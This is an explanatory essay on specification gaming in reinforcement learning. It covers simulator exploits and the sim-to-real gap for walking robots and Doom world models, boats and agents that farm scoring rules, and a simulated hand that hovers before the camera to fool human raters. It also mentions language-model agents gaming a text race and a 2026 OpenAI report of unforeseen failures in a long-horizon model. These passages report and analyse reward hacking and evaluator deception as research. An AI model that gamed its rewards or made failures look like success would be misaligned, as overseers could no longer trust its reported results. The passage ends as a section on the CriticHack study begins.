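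Baker and colleagues call their environment "physically grounded" and hoped that competition would produce skills relevant to humans. But they tested transfer only on other tasks, such as building a shelter, in the same kind of simulator, where agents could still push themselves along without touching the floor. Success on such tasks can't show which of the six strategies would work with real boxes. Fort building probably would, since it needs only objects that block the view and stay where the hiders put them.

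Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari video games to test whether an algorithm can learn to score highly, it doesn't matter whether the algorithm uses a loophole. They even regard loopholes as a good sign in that setting, because finding one takes ingenuity. The loophole did matter for Foerster's team, because their benchmark was supposed to show whether agents could learn to cooperate in battle, and agents that ran away from the battle provided no evidence about that.

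### The objection that reality has no simulator bugs

An exploit that depends on a bug in a simulator will fail in the real world. Box surfing needs an agent that can push itself along without pushing against anything, which no robot can do. A ramp cannot slip through a brick wall because of a mistake in calculating contact. A sceptic might conclude that none of this matters for machines in the physical world.

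Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection in their 2020 article, and they attribute the problem to the designer's false assumption, "a failure of abstraction", rather than to the bug. A designer always works with a simplified picture of a system, and an agent can exploit any place where the picture is wrong. One simulated robot was supposed to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It could do this because its designer had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics.

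In their traffic example, the designer of a traffic management system overlooks a security hole in the routing software. The designer may have deliberately assumed that the software was safe, but more likely never thought about whether it was. Krakovna and colleagues expect such oversights to become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

The objection and the reply are compatible. Surfing would not work on a real floor, but designers can make the same sort of mistake about a real system as the one that made surfing possible in the simulator. A search that found one flaw in a simulator might find a quite different one in a city's software.

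The traffic system is hypothetical, but the tic-tac-toe tournament is a small real case of the same kind. The students assumed, perhaps without thinking about it, that nobody would play a million squares away, and an optimizer exploited that false assumption in working software.

The traffic example also shows that a training environment can be partly a stand-in and partly real. Suppose a city trains its traffic controller on simulated cars but connects it to the same routing software that runs the real signals. A trick that relies on how the simulated cars brake would fail on real streets, but one that relies on a bug in the routing software would still work because the real signals use the same software. To judge what will carry over, engineers should therefore ask which parts of the training environment they will also deploy.

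So the reply shows that exploits of this kind are possible in real systems, but not that they are common. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by then, drawn from existing lists and contributions. Like the anecdotes about digital evolution, these examples can't be used to estimate how often such exploits occur in simulators, let alone in deployed machines.

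In its account of the hide-and-seek project, OpenAI says that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or a physics engine. This is useful testimony from people who build such environments, but it concerns simulators, where an optimizer has far more opportunities than it would on a street. The hide-and-seek agents played roughly a thousand games a second, and surfing appeared only after 380 million games. If a game with physical robots took one minute, a single arena would need more than 700 years to host that many.

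Real trials can also do harm, which discourages random search. A traffic controller that tried random commands on a live network would cause jams, and its operators would probably switch it off long before it found a rare bug. These limits apply less to software, because an optimizer can practise on an exact copy that is easy to make. They also apply less to agents that can reason about a system's weaknesses, since such agents may need far fewer attempts to find one.

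Reports from real use are beginning to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that OpenAI staff used on a limited scale. They observed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. This supports the point that designers don't foresee everything an agent will do in a real system. To estimate how often agents exploit flaws in such systems, researchers would also need to count the deployments without such failures.

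## A walking robot and a Doom player tested outside their simulators

Nobody built one of Sims's twitching swimmers or put a box-surfing robot on a real floor, so the prediction that their tricks would fail in the real world is based only on physics. Two other sets of experiments ran the same policies inside and outside the simulator. One used a small walking robot, and the other used an agent that learned the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. In both, some policies lost most of their score when run outside the simulation, and the researchers found a way to reduce the loss.

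### A gait that went a third as far

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux evolved gaits for a four-legged robot made from a robotics kit, with two motors in each leg. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds. *Crossing the Reality Gap* describes the controller, which has only two adjustable numbers, p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1. At time t in seconds, the target angle of a motor in degrees is

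angle = 75 × [d·p₁ − p₂·sin(2πt − φ)]

Here d is 1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, and φ makes each lower motor run a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. p₁ sets the middle position of each joint, and p₂ sets how far the joint swings. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.4, every joint swings 30 degrees either way around a middle position of 15 or −15 degrees, once a second.

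In each of 10 runs, the team evolved gaits in simulation and then tested the best one on the robot. These gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality. The dynamics term is therefore 883 mm, about two thirds of the simulated score. The measurement term was probably close to zero, because a motion-capture system tracked the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, compared with 55 mm in simulation, so some of the ten gaits must have transferred much better than others.

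With only two numbers to vary, the team could map the whole range of gaits, with p₁ on one axis, p₂ on the other and the distance covered as the height. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot, which comes to more than 15 hours of walking, and interpolated between the points. The simulated map has four main peaks. The real one is noisier and seems to have only one. The high areas of the two maps overlap in a small zone, where gaits cover more than 900 mm and look much the same in both settings. Gaits in the top left corner go far in simulation but do very badly on the robot.

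Nothing steers an optimizer that works only from the simulated map toward the zone that both maps share. Koos's team attribute the mismatch mainly to slipping feet, which the simulated contact model reproduces poorly, and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow. The robot could walk much farther than 411 mm. Its best gaits covered about 1,500 mm, farther than the average winner went even in simulation. The search had therefore missed good real gaits as well as overrating bad ones.

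### Searching for gaits that transfer

Sims had repaired the simulated physics, but Koos's team left their simulator unchanged and trained a predictor of where it could be trusted, a method they call the transferability approach. The predictor uses the distance covered in a simulated gait, the average height of the robot's body and its final heading to estimate how closely the real robot's path would match the simulated one. Height is useful because simulated robots often bounce unrealistically when they hit the ground.

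Evolution then selected gaits for both a long simulated distance and a good predicted match. Every 20 generations, the team ran the gait that differed most from the others on the real robot and used the result to update the predictor. After 200 generations, they chose the fastest gait whose predicted match was above a set threshold.

Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, report that the resulting gait covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, after only 11 tests on the robot. The distance lost in moving from simulation to the robot fell from about 68% to 8%. The method also outperformed both evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 tests and taking a gait that had won in simulation and adjusting it on the robot.

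The method worked partly because the simulator already modelled some good gaits accurately. If every fast gait had depended on faulty contact physics, the predictor could only have steered the search towards slow ones. Koos's team also note that the problem was easy, with two numbers to set and many good solutions. A search over thousands of network weights would have far more simulator errors to exploit, and 11 tests might not reveal them.

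### An agent that stopped monsters from firing

Engineers wrote the simulators described so far by hand. A program can also learn to simulate an environment from recordings of it, producing what researchers call a world model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one on a scenario from Doom, a first-person shooting game. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent must dodge them by moving left or right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

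One network learned to compress each picture from 10,000 recorded games of random play into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, used the current set of numbers and the agent's action to predict the next set and whether the agent was about to die. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable weights then evolved entirely inside the world model.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the model from ever shooting during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear, which no movement can do in real Doom. This was a dynamics exploit, because the agent did survive in the learned game, which simulated fireballs incorrectly.

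Two features of the set-up made such tricks easier to find. The world model had learned from random play, so its predictions could be badly wrong for sequences of moves that random play rarely produced. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, whereas a human player sees only the screen, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a state without fireballs.

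### What randomness did to the scores

The world model assigns probabilities to several possible futures, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature (τ) controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested each one in the actual game. The agents' scores appear below with standard deviations, and the last column is the first score minus the second.

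| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

Random moves score about 210 in the game, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than chance in the game. The agent with the best score in the game had the fourth-best score in the model.

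The temperature, τ, changes how often unlikely events happen. Suppose the model gives a monster a 10% chance of firing at some moment when τ = 1. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With this formula, the chance is about 13% at τ = 1.15, about 1% at τ = 0.5, and less than one in a billion at τ = 0.1.

A higher temperature also makes precise tricks unreliable. To prevent a fireball, the agent has to take the model's memory through a particular sequence of states, which a random jump can disrupt. Dodging is more reliable because the agent can watch the fireballs and react to their movement. Evolution inside a noisy model therefore favours dodging, which also works in the real game. Too much noise makes the learned game too hard for the agent to learn much, which may be why the real score fell again at 1.30.

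However, the first row of the table is not evidence of an exploit, because Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at τ = 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Standing still would have earned an almost perfect score. The scores therefore didn't separate good policies from bad ones, and evolution produced an agent that had learned nothing about fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber do not tie the fireball trick to any one row, so the table shows how well each agent transferred but not how much of each loss came from exploitation.

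The agent that succeeded at a temperature of 1.15 trained without the real game, but Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to know which temperature was best.

### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

A modelling error becomes an exploit only when a policy is selected because of it. Comparing the selected policy's error with the average error for unselected policies separates exploitation from ordinary error. At τ = 0.10 in Doom, the model would have overrated any policy by a similar amount, so this was ordinary modelling error. The walking robot's two maps would allow the same comparison for gaits.

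Picking the highest-scoring option can inflate its score even when the simulator is right on average. Muratore and colleagues call this simulation optimization bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gait A really covers 600 mm and gait B covers 500 mm. For each gait independently, the simulator is equally likely to be 200 mm too high or 200 mm too low, which gives four equally likely cases.

| A in simulation | B in simulation | Winner | Winner in simulation | Winner in reality |
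|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 700 | A | 800 | 600 |
| 800 | 300 | A | 800 | 600 |
| 400 | 700 | B | 700 | 500 |
| 400 | 300 | A | 400 | 600 |
| | | Average | 675 | 575 |

The winner's simulated distance averages 675 mm, and the best gait really covers 600 mm, so the bias is 75 mm. The winner's real distance averages only 575 mm because the simulator's errors sometimes make the worse gait win. The distance would drop by an average of 100 mm on transfer to the real robot, even though the simulator's errors average zero for each gait.

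Muratore and colleagues give the example of a person in a catapult who might be on Mars or Venus and wants to be thrown as low as possible. The person must use a sample of simulated launches on both planets to choose one spring setting. If the sample contains too many launches from Mars, the setting will suit Mars too well. With 30 launches, the throw is about 0.9 metres higher than the simulation predicted, and this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

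A larger sample of simulators helps only if some of them have physics like the real system's. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real robot. For example, if every simulator in the sample leaves out slipping feet, adding more simulators with the same omission doesn't help.

When policies are not selected for their simulated scores, errors in a simulator can lower those scores as easily as raise them. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares existing general-purpose robot policies, which were not selected this way, on real tasks and on simulated copies of them. One policy, π0, stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. No policy did better in simulation than in reality at stacking dishes, storing a marker or throwing away trash.

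*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines exploitability in terms of how two models of an environment rank policies. The models are exploitable if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under one model but lower under the other. A simulator that added 500 mm to the distance walked with every gait would be badly wrong but not exploitable, because the best simulated gait would still be the best real one.

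The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. A slightly better simulator will therefore not eliminate the problem. But a search need not end in disaster, because even a single reversal in how the models rank two nearly equal policies counts as exploitation.

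It also compares faulty dynamics with faulty rewards. One can always redescribe model exploitation as optimizing the wrong reward in the true environment, but some faulty rewards cannot be redescribed as faulty dynamics. For example, if an agent's reward depends only on which button it presses, an error in the reward can change which policy scores best, but an error in the simulated physics cannot. Perfect physics would therefore not prevent every measurement exploit.

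### How far better simulators have narrowed the gap

Engineers can correct the simulated physics or train a policy to tolerate its errors. The main technique for training a tolerant policy is domain randomization, which varies properties such as mass, friction and delay between simulated trials. A trick that needs one exact friction value then fails in most trials, much as the fireball trick failed in a noisy model. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when the roboticist Nick Jakobi proposed hiding badly modelled effects in noise. *Crossing the Reality Gap* objects that he gave no general method for deciding what to make noisy.

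Muratore and colleagues tested randomization on two machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on randomized physics transferred to the hardware in most trials. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed every pole trial and all but two ball trials.

Randomly varying a simulator cannot make up for a large enough error in it. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot called Minitaur. The real robot fell over immediately when it ran a controller trained in their first simulator. They then modelled how its motors lose strength at high current and added the delay between sensing and acting, typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the main controller. After these changes, a galloping gait ran at 1.34 metres a second in simulation and 1.18 on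 the robot, about 12% slower.

Tan and colleagues also tested which changes mattered for a second gait, trotting. Controllers that had practised against random pushes in the old simulator still did badly on the robot, while those that practised in the improved simulator performed about equally well in simulation and on the robot. Randomization made controllers more robust to changes in the robot's body but lowered their best performance, because they learned to move cautiously.

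By 2026, according to *Physical AI*, policies for legged robots trained on randomized physics and motor models learned from data routinely transferred to the real machine without further training. Aljalbout and colleagues add that domain randomization helped produce drones that race at the level of human champions. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), a policy trained with domain randomization succeeded more than 90% of the time on a real excavator, while one trained without the main randomization succeeded less than 20% of the time.

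Transfer is harder for robots that handle objects, and *Physical AI* reports that it usually requires some real data. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a robot that turns a polystyrene cube succeeded in 99.2% of simulated trials and 76% of real ones (19 out of 25). The real cube turned too far or not far enough, and its corners wore down during the experiments. Much of the gap is ordinary modelling error. Selection may have widened it, because the policy made sharp turns by pivoting the cube on a corner, and nothing in a simulated search discourages a manoeuvre that needs exact contact.

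*PGDG* (2026) traces most of its real-world failures to a similar cause. Its simulator treats cardboard boxes as rigid, but real cardboard gives way under pressure, so the boxes slipped from the robot's grip. Policies trained to recover from mistakes handled the slipping better, although their simulated cardboard was no more realistic.

### Agents still exploit learned world models

World models have improved greatly since the Doom experiment, and some now generate realistic video of a robot's surroundings, but agents still exploit them. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner had to move a cube with a robot arm in a benchmark task. Its world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it, and the planner exploited this error. A better search could not have helped, because the plans were already good according to the model.

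The researchers ran the planner in the benchmark itself, recorded its failures, trained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6% to 84.8% with one of the two world models they tested, and from 83.4% to 88.6% with the other. They still could not predict when the exploitation would return.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, made this kind of repair part of training a physical humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They searched for policies that got falsely high scores because of errors in the world model or the learned reward, ran those policies on the real robot, and added recordings of the results to the training data. Seven rounds produced 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data used to train the final model. A policy trained entirely inside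 that model then worked on the robot.

The method used by Amigo and colleagues resembles the transferability approach, since both use a few real trials to find where a simulation is wrong. Koos's team used the results to steer the search away from those places, while Amigo's team used them to correct the model. Amigo's team also looked for errors in the reward, so their method can uncover measurement exploits too, provided that someone checks what the robot really did.

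More training data does not guarantee a more useful model. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines learned simulators for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. A simulator trained on 6 million recorded steps predicted new data more accurately than an earlier published model. A policy that walked properly in a conventional physics simulator also walked without trouble in the earlier model, but it fell in 15.5% of its trials in the new one. No search had targeted these errors, so they were not exploits, but they show that a low average prediction error can hide mistakes in the situations a policy reaches.

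Other researchers try to keep agents away from unreliable predictions, because errors build up over a long imagined sequence. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second model to estimate how far an imagined sequence has departed from reality and uses that estimate during training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur. But a survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), cautions that checking whether a model has enough data to support a prediction does not by itself show that the policy improves real results.

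### A trick that stops working can still break the robot

When an exploit of simulated physics fails in the real world, the policy loses its unearned score but keeps issuing the same commands. Feldt's braking programs would still have pulled the cable with enormous force on a real runway. Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits modelling errors can damage the robot, and Aljalbout and colleagues add that it can also harm the robot's surroundings and people nearby.

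The harm depends on the machine. Koos's small robot mostly just failed to walk far. If an excavator's controller were as wrong about contact with the ground, the excavator could hit a wall or a worker. Even a simple fall can be expensive, and Tan and colleagues give the risk of damage from falls as one reason to train walking robots in simulation.

This makes transfer tests riskier for the policies that most need them. Amigo and colleagues deliberately ran known exploits on a humanoid. Their final policy sent ten commands a second, and each could change a joint's target by at most 0.02 radians, which limits the target's speed to about 11 degrees a second. Such a limit gives an operator time to stop the robot, but a slow arm can still press too hard against something.

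## A boat that circled for points and a block turned upside down

A policy can earn a misleading score even when the physics is sound and the sensors are accurate. The boat did hit the target, and the face of the brick did rise, but the designer gave points for the wrong event. These measurement exploits arise at the scoring stage. More accurate physics should not stop them, because real boats, bricks and towers can do the same things. The best-known case only partly fits that expectation.

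### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race, and most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress through it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. The agent drove in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

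An example with invented numbers shows why circling can score more than racing. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth one point each and takes 100 seconds to finish, and three targets in the lagoon return every 6 seconds. A boat that races scores 40 points. A boat that circles scores 3 points every 6 seconds, or 50 in the same time. If the targets did not return, circling would score only 3.

The exploit therefore needs both a scoring rule that doesn't count finishing the race and targets that reappear. The game's makers designed the targets to reappear, so this is not a physics error. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. They conclude that one can't judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment.

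Realistic water would not change the boat's score. On a real lake with buoys that spring upright again, a boat trained on the same rule could circle for points just as well. If the buoys stayed down until someone reset them, the boat would still circle, but its score would drop from 50 to 3. That loss would count in the dynamics term even though nobody had got the physics wrong.

Dharna and colleagues describe similar behaviour in a 2021 competition for programs that play NetHack, a game about fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon. Many high-scoring programs stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over.

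### Enemies whose shields grow back

The StarCraft benchmark, in which agents fled the battle and let the game's own AI win it, also had a scoring problem. Its default reward gives points for damaging enemy soldiers, killing them and winning. Some soldiers have shields that absorb damage before they lose health, and Samvelyan and colleagues note that these shields can regenerate if nobody hits them for a while.

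Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. Instead of finishing off an enemy, they repeatedly let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again.

*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists rewards of 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. Suppose that each point of damage also earns one point, and that the last enemy has a 50-point shield that recharges. Killing that enemy earns 210 points, once. Shooting its shield away earns 50 points each time, so doing it five times earns more than winning.

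The agents would score most by farming the shield until just before the time limit and then killing the enemy, because a battle that reaches the limit counts as a defeat. They could win every battle this way, so the win rate, the benchmark's real goal, would look perfect.

Real soldiers have no such shields, but many real things replenish themselves or can be put back. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it collects could earn more points by emptying its bag on the carpet and collecting the same dust again.

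### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The points for damage are an example of reward shaping, which rewards an agent for steps towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Krakovna and colleagues put the boat's targets in the same category. They add that shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based".

A potential is a number Φ that says how far along a situation is, such as the boat's distance along the course. The agent's reward for each step is the change in that number:

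reward = Φ(after) − Φ(before)

Over a whole run, the values of Φ between the first and last situations cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). A loop that returns to its starting situation therefore earns zero. (If later rewards count for less, the formula multiplies Φ(after) by the same discount.) In StarCraft, Φ could be the damage that the enemy army has not yet recovered from. The agents would then lose 50 points when a shield regrows by 50, and would only regain those points by shooting it away.

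*Growing Action Spaces* (2019) tries to prevent the problem by weighting the rewards. In its StarCraft battles, damage to the whole enemy army is worth 1, killing every unit 4 and winning 8, so that damage can never be worth more than victory. That guarantee assumes enemies do not heal. If an army could regain half its health 20 times, damage alone would be worth more than 10, unless the reward calculation subtracted the regained health. It may do so, since it uses the change in total health between steps.

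Potential-based rewards protect only the goal that the designer has written down. If that description of success is wrong, an agent can still exploit it.

### The block turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The team therefore added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it.

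The agent learned to flip the red brick over. Popov and colleagues attribute this to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. The bottom face is at height zero when the brick stands on the table, so a higher bottom face seems to show that the arm has lifted the brick. Turning the brick upside down also raises that face, by the height of the brick.

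The published version of the grasping reward requires the brick to be at least 3 centimetres above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". A Duplo brick is a little over 2 centimetres tall, so one lying upside down would not qualify. But a brick flicked into the air would qualify for a moment, so even this rule relies on the assumption that only a held brick can be that high, which a search could test.

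Another version of the reward produced an agent that grasped the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In the published version, each step with the brick in the air earns 0.25 and each step with a finished stack earns 1. Holding the brick for all 150 steps would earn at most 37.5, while policies that stacked reliably earned over 100. If the faulty version used similar values, stacking was still the best policy, but the search found a lower-scoring policy that was easier to reach.

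The same thing can happen in a boat race. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a small text-based race that rewarded stepping on arrow tiles around a circuit, without telling them the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao call the stepping an exploit, but GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 points, against 24.07 for Qwen3. The scoring rule favoured racing, unlike the one in CoastRunners, which favoured circling, and GPT-5-mini failed to find the better strategy.

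Flipping a brick doesn't depend on simulated physics. Popov and colleagues found in early trials that performance and learning speed on a physical arm generally matched the simulation. They did not report trying the flip on the arm, but a real arm can surely turn a brick over. Whether the flip would be rewarded depends on how the engineers measure success. A real robot needs extra equipment to locate the bricks. The flip would still be rewarded if that equipment tracks the bottom face and the rule stays the same, but not if the engineers judge success from a photograph of the finished stack.

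### Towers that fell and poles that somersaulted

Karl Sims, whose swimmers gained energy from calculation errors, also had trouble with land creatures that broke no physical law. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, instead of evolving limbs to push themselves along. Some added a somersault to travel farther.

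When a uniform tower of height H topples without slipping at its base, its centre moves sideways by H/2. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of H/20 metres per second, so a 10-metre tower averages half a metre per second without walking. A real tower would do the same. The energy comes from standing the tower upright beforehand. Because the tower can fall only once, a longer trial would reduce the advantage, and over 100 seconds the same fall would average only 5 centimetres per second.

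Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before the trial began. The program switched off friction and muscles until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and then began to measure speed. In another experiment, where two creatures competed for a cube, he made taller creatures start farther away so that they could not win by falling on it.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. His first rule scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. It usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the rule to score the height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start, so that a tower standing still would score nothing.

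Under the new rule, some very tall creatures scored almost ten times as well. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the creature scored highly without jumping.

The table compares how three rules score a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres and an imaginary 70-centimetre pole with a heavy head. The scores are rough estimates in centimetres.

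| What the rule scores | Jumper | Pole standing still | Pole somersaulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | 7 | 0 | Up to 70 |
| Greatest height of whichever block is lowest at the time | 7 | 0 | About 0 |

Sims probably used the last rule for his own jumpers. It defeats both of Krcah's cheats, because a creature scores only when its whole body is off the ground. But Sims's jumpers got off the ground by exploiting an error in the collision code, which no scoring rule of this kind would prevent. A perfect physics simulation would not have stopped Krcah's poles, since a real top-heavy pole also swings its foot up when it topples.

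### Repairs need someone to watch

One could object, with good evidence, that these are beginner's mistakes that anyone can fix after watching the agent for a minute. Sims stopped the falling towers with one extra step, and Popov and colleagues eventually trained a policy that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also found that the agent could learn without the smaller rewards, from the reward for a finished stack alone, when they started attempts at points along the path of an already trained controller. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling.

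But Krcah had written his second rule to exclude the towers he saw under the first, and the next set of scores looked like a great success. He had to watch the creatures to discover that the best ones were somersaulting instead of jumping. He could not have learned this from the scores, because a better jump could have produced the same tenfold improvement.

The StarCraft team may have had a similar experience. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents began fleeing battles after the team fixed the shield problem. But Jakob Foerster himself places the fleeing in the first experiments without shaping rewards, so the order is uncertain.

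Designing a reward is often a search too. Booth, Knox and colleagues write that experts typically design detailed reward functions by ad hoc trial and error. A designer who watches an agent, adjusts the reward and trains again will remove the tricks that have appeared, but the agent may find others in the next round. Dharna and colleagues advise researchers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended goal and the scored one is probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution, though they did not count cases.

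Researchers can automate some of this watching by recording a second measure that training does not use. A count of finished races would have shown at once that the boat was not finishing. For Krcah's creatures, a useful second measure would have been whether every block left the ground, but he would have had to think of it before he saw the somersault.

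## Robots that only seemed to succeed: from a simulated hand to a real drawer

The boat and the flipped brick earned points under rules that a programmer had written. For many tasks, nobody can write a good rule, although anyone can recognise success on sight. Researchers therefore often have people, or networks trained on people's judgements, decide from pictures whether a robot has succeeded. A policy can then score well by looking successful on camera without completing the task.

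### A hand between the camera and the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp objects while people judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it seemed to be holding the object when it wasn't.

The research paper on the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), explains how such judgements become a reward. A person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and says which is better. A reward model gives every moment of behaviour a number, and its training adjusts those numbers until they predict people's choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

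P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. People make some mistakes even when the difference is clear, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 95% to about 91%.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score higher on the reward model, and people again compare clips of its behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which people made in under an hour, while the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours. The reward model, rather than a person, scored almost all of that practice.

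The hand's trick worked because a single camera records an object's direction but little about its distance. Suppose the object is 100 centimetres from the camera and the hand hovers on the same line of sight at 90 centimetres. Both appear at the same spot in the picture. The hand looks about 11% larger than it would at the object, which a person watching a two-second clip will hardly notice. A second camera at the side would show the 10-centimetre gap.

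Once people prefer such clips, the reward model gives hovering about the same score as grasping. Hovering is also easier to discover because the hand only has to be in the right direction, while a grasp also needs the right distance and finger positions.

This was a measurement exploit, because the hand held nothing even in the simulation. The fault was mainly in the sensing, since the picture gave too little information about depth. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

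More feedback from the same camera would not have helped, because people would have misjudged the hovering hand again and each new comparison would have reinforced the mistake. Further feedback does help when people can see the failure. Christiano and colleagues found that people have to keep comparing clips throughout training, because a reward model trained only on early behaviour scores later behaviour incorrectly. In the video game Pong, agents trained against such a model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This produced extremely long rallies, and a person who sees one can correct the model.

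OpenAI gives no figures for how often the trick occurred and describes no test on a real robot. The trick doesn't depend on faulty physics, so a real robot hand could do the same by hovering in front of a camera. It might not fool people as easily, because a real scene has shadows and other depth cues that a bare simulation may lack.

### Photographs of success

An engineer can also photograph finished tasks and train a network, called a success classifier, to estimate the probability that a new picture shows success. Singh, Yang and colleagues trained a physical robot arm with such a classifier in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). They warn that a policy can reach situations unlike any in the training pictures, which the classifier wrongly classifies as successes.

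To address this, they had a person label, at regular intervals, whether the picture that the classifier had rated highest since the last check showed success. Labeling the pictures that the classifier was least sure of worked less well. A policy is trained to get high ratings, so the errors that matter are failures that the classifier confidently rates as successes.

They combined these questions with an existing method called VICE, which retrains the classifier by treating every situation the policy reaches as an example of failure. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. It failed all ten trials of each task with a plain classifier, but succeeded every time with the combined method, after 25 to 75 questions per task. The failures don't prove that the policy exploited the plain classifier, since a classifier that gave no useful guidance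 would have produced the same result. But the danger of exploitation was familiar enough that *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training physical robots, includes VICE to protect against it.

The cloth task also produced a measurement exploit on a real robot, with no simulator involved. For comparison, Singh and colleagues trained a policy on a hand-written reward that measured only the gripper's distance from its final position. The arm moved the gripper straight there and left the cloth badly draped.

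Asking people whether a robot succeeded works only if the picture they see shows what matters. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that has to minimise visible clutter and hides things under tables. A person looking at a photograph of the room would also think the robot had succeeded.

### A reward model that paid for the wrong drawer

Training a new classifier for every task takes work, so researchers have built reward models, such as Robometer, that can score how well a video of a robot matches any written instruction. *CriticHack* tested what happens when a policy is trained to maximize Robometer's scores.

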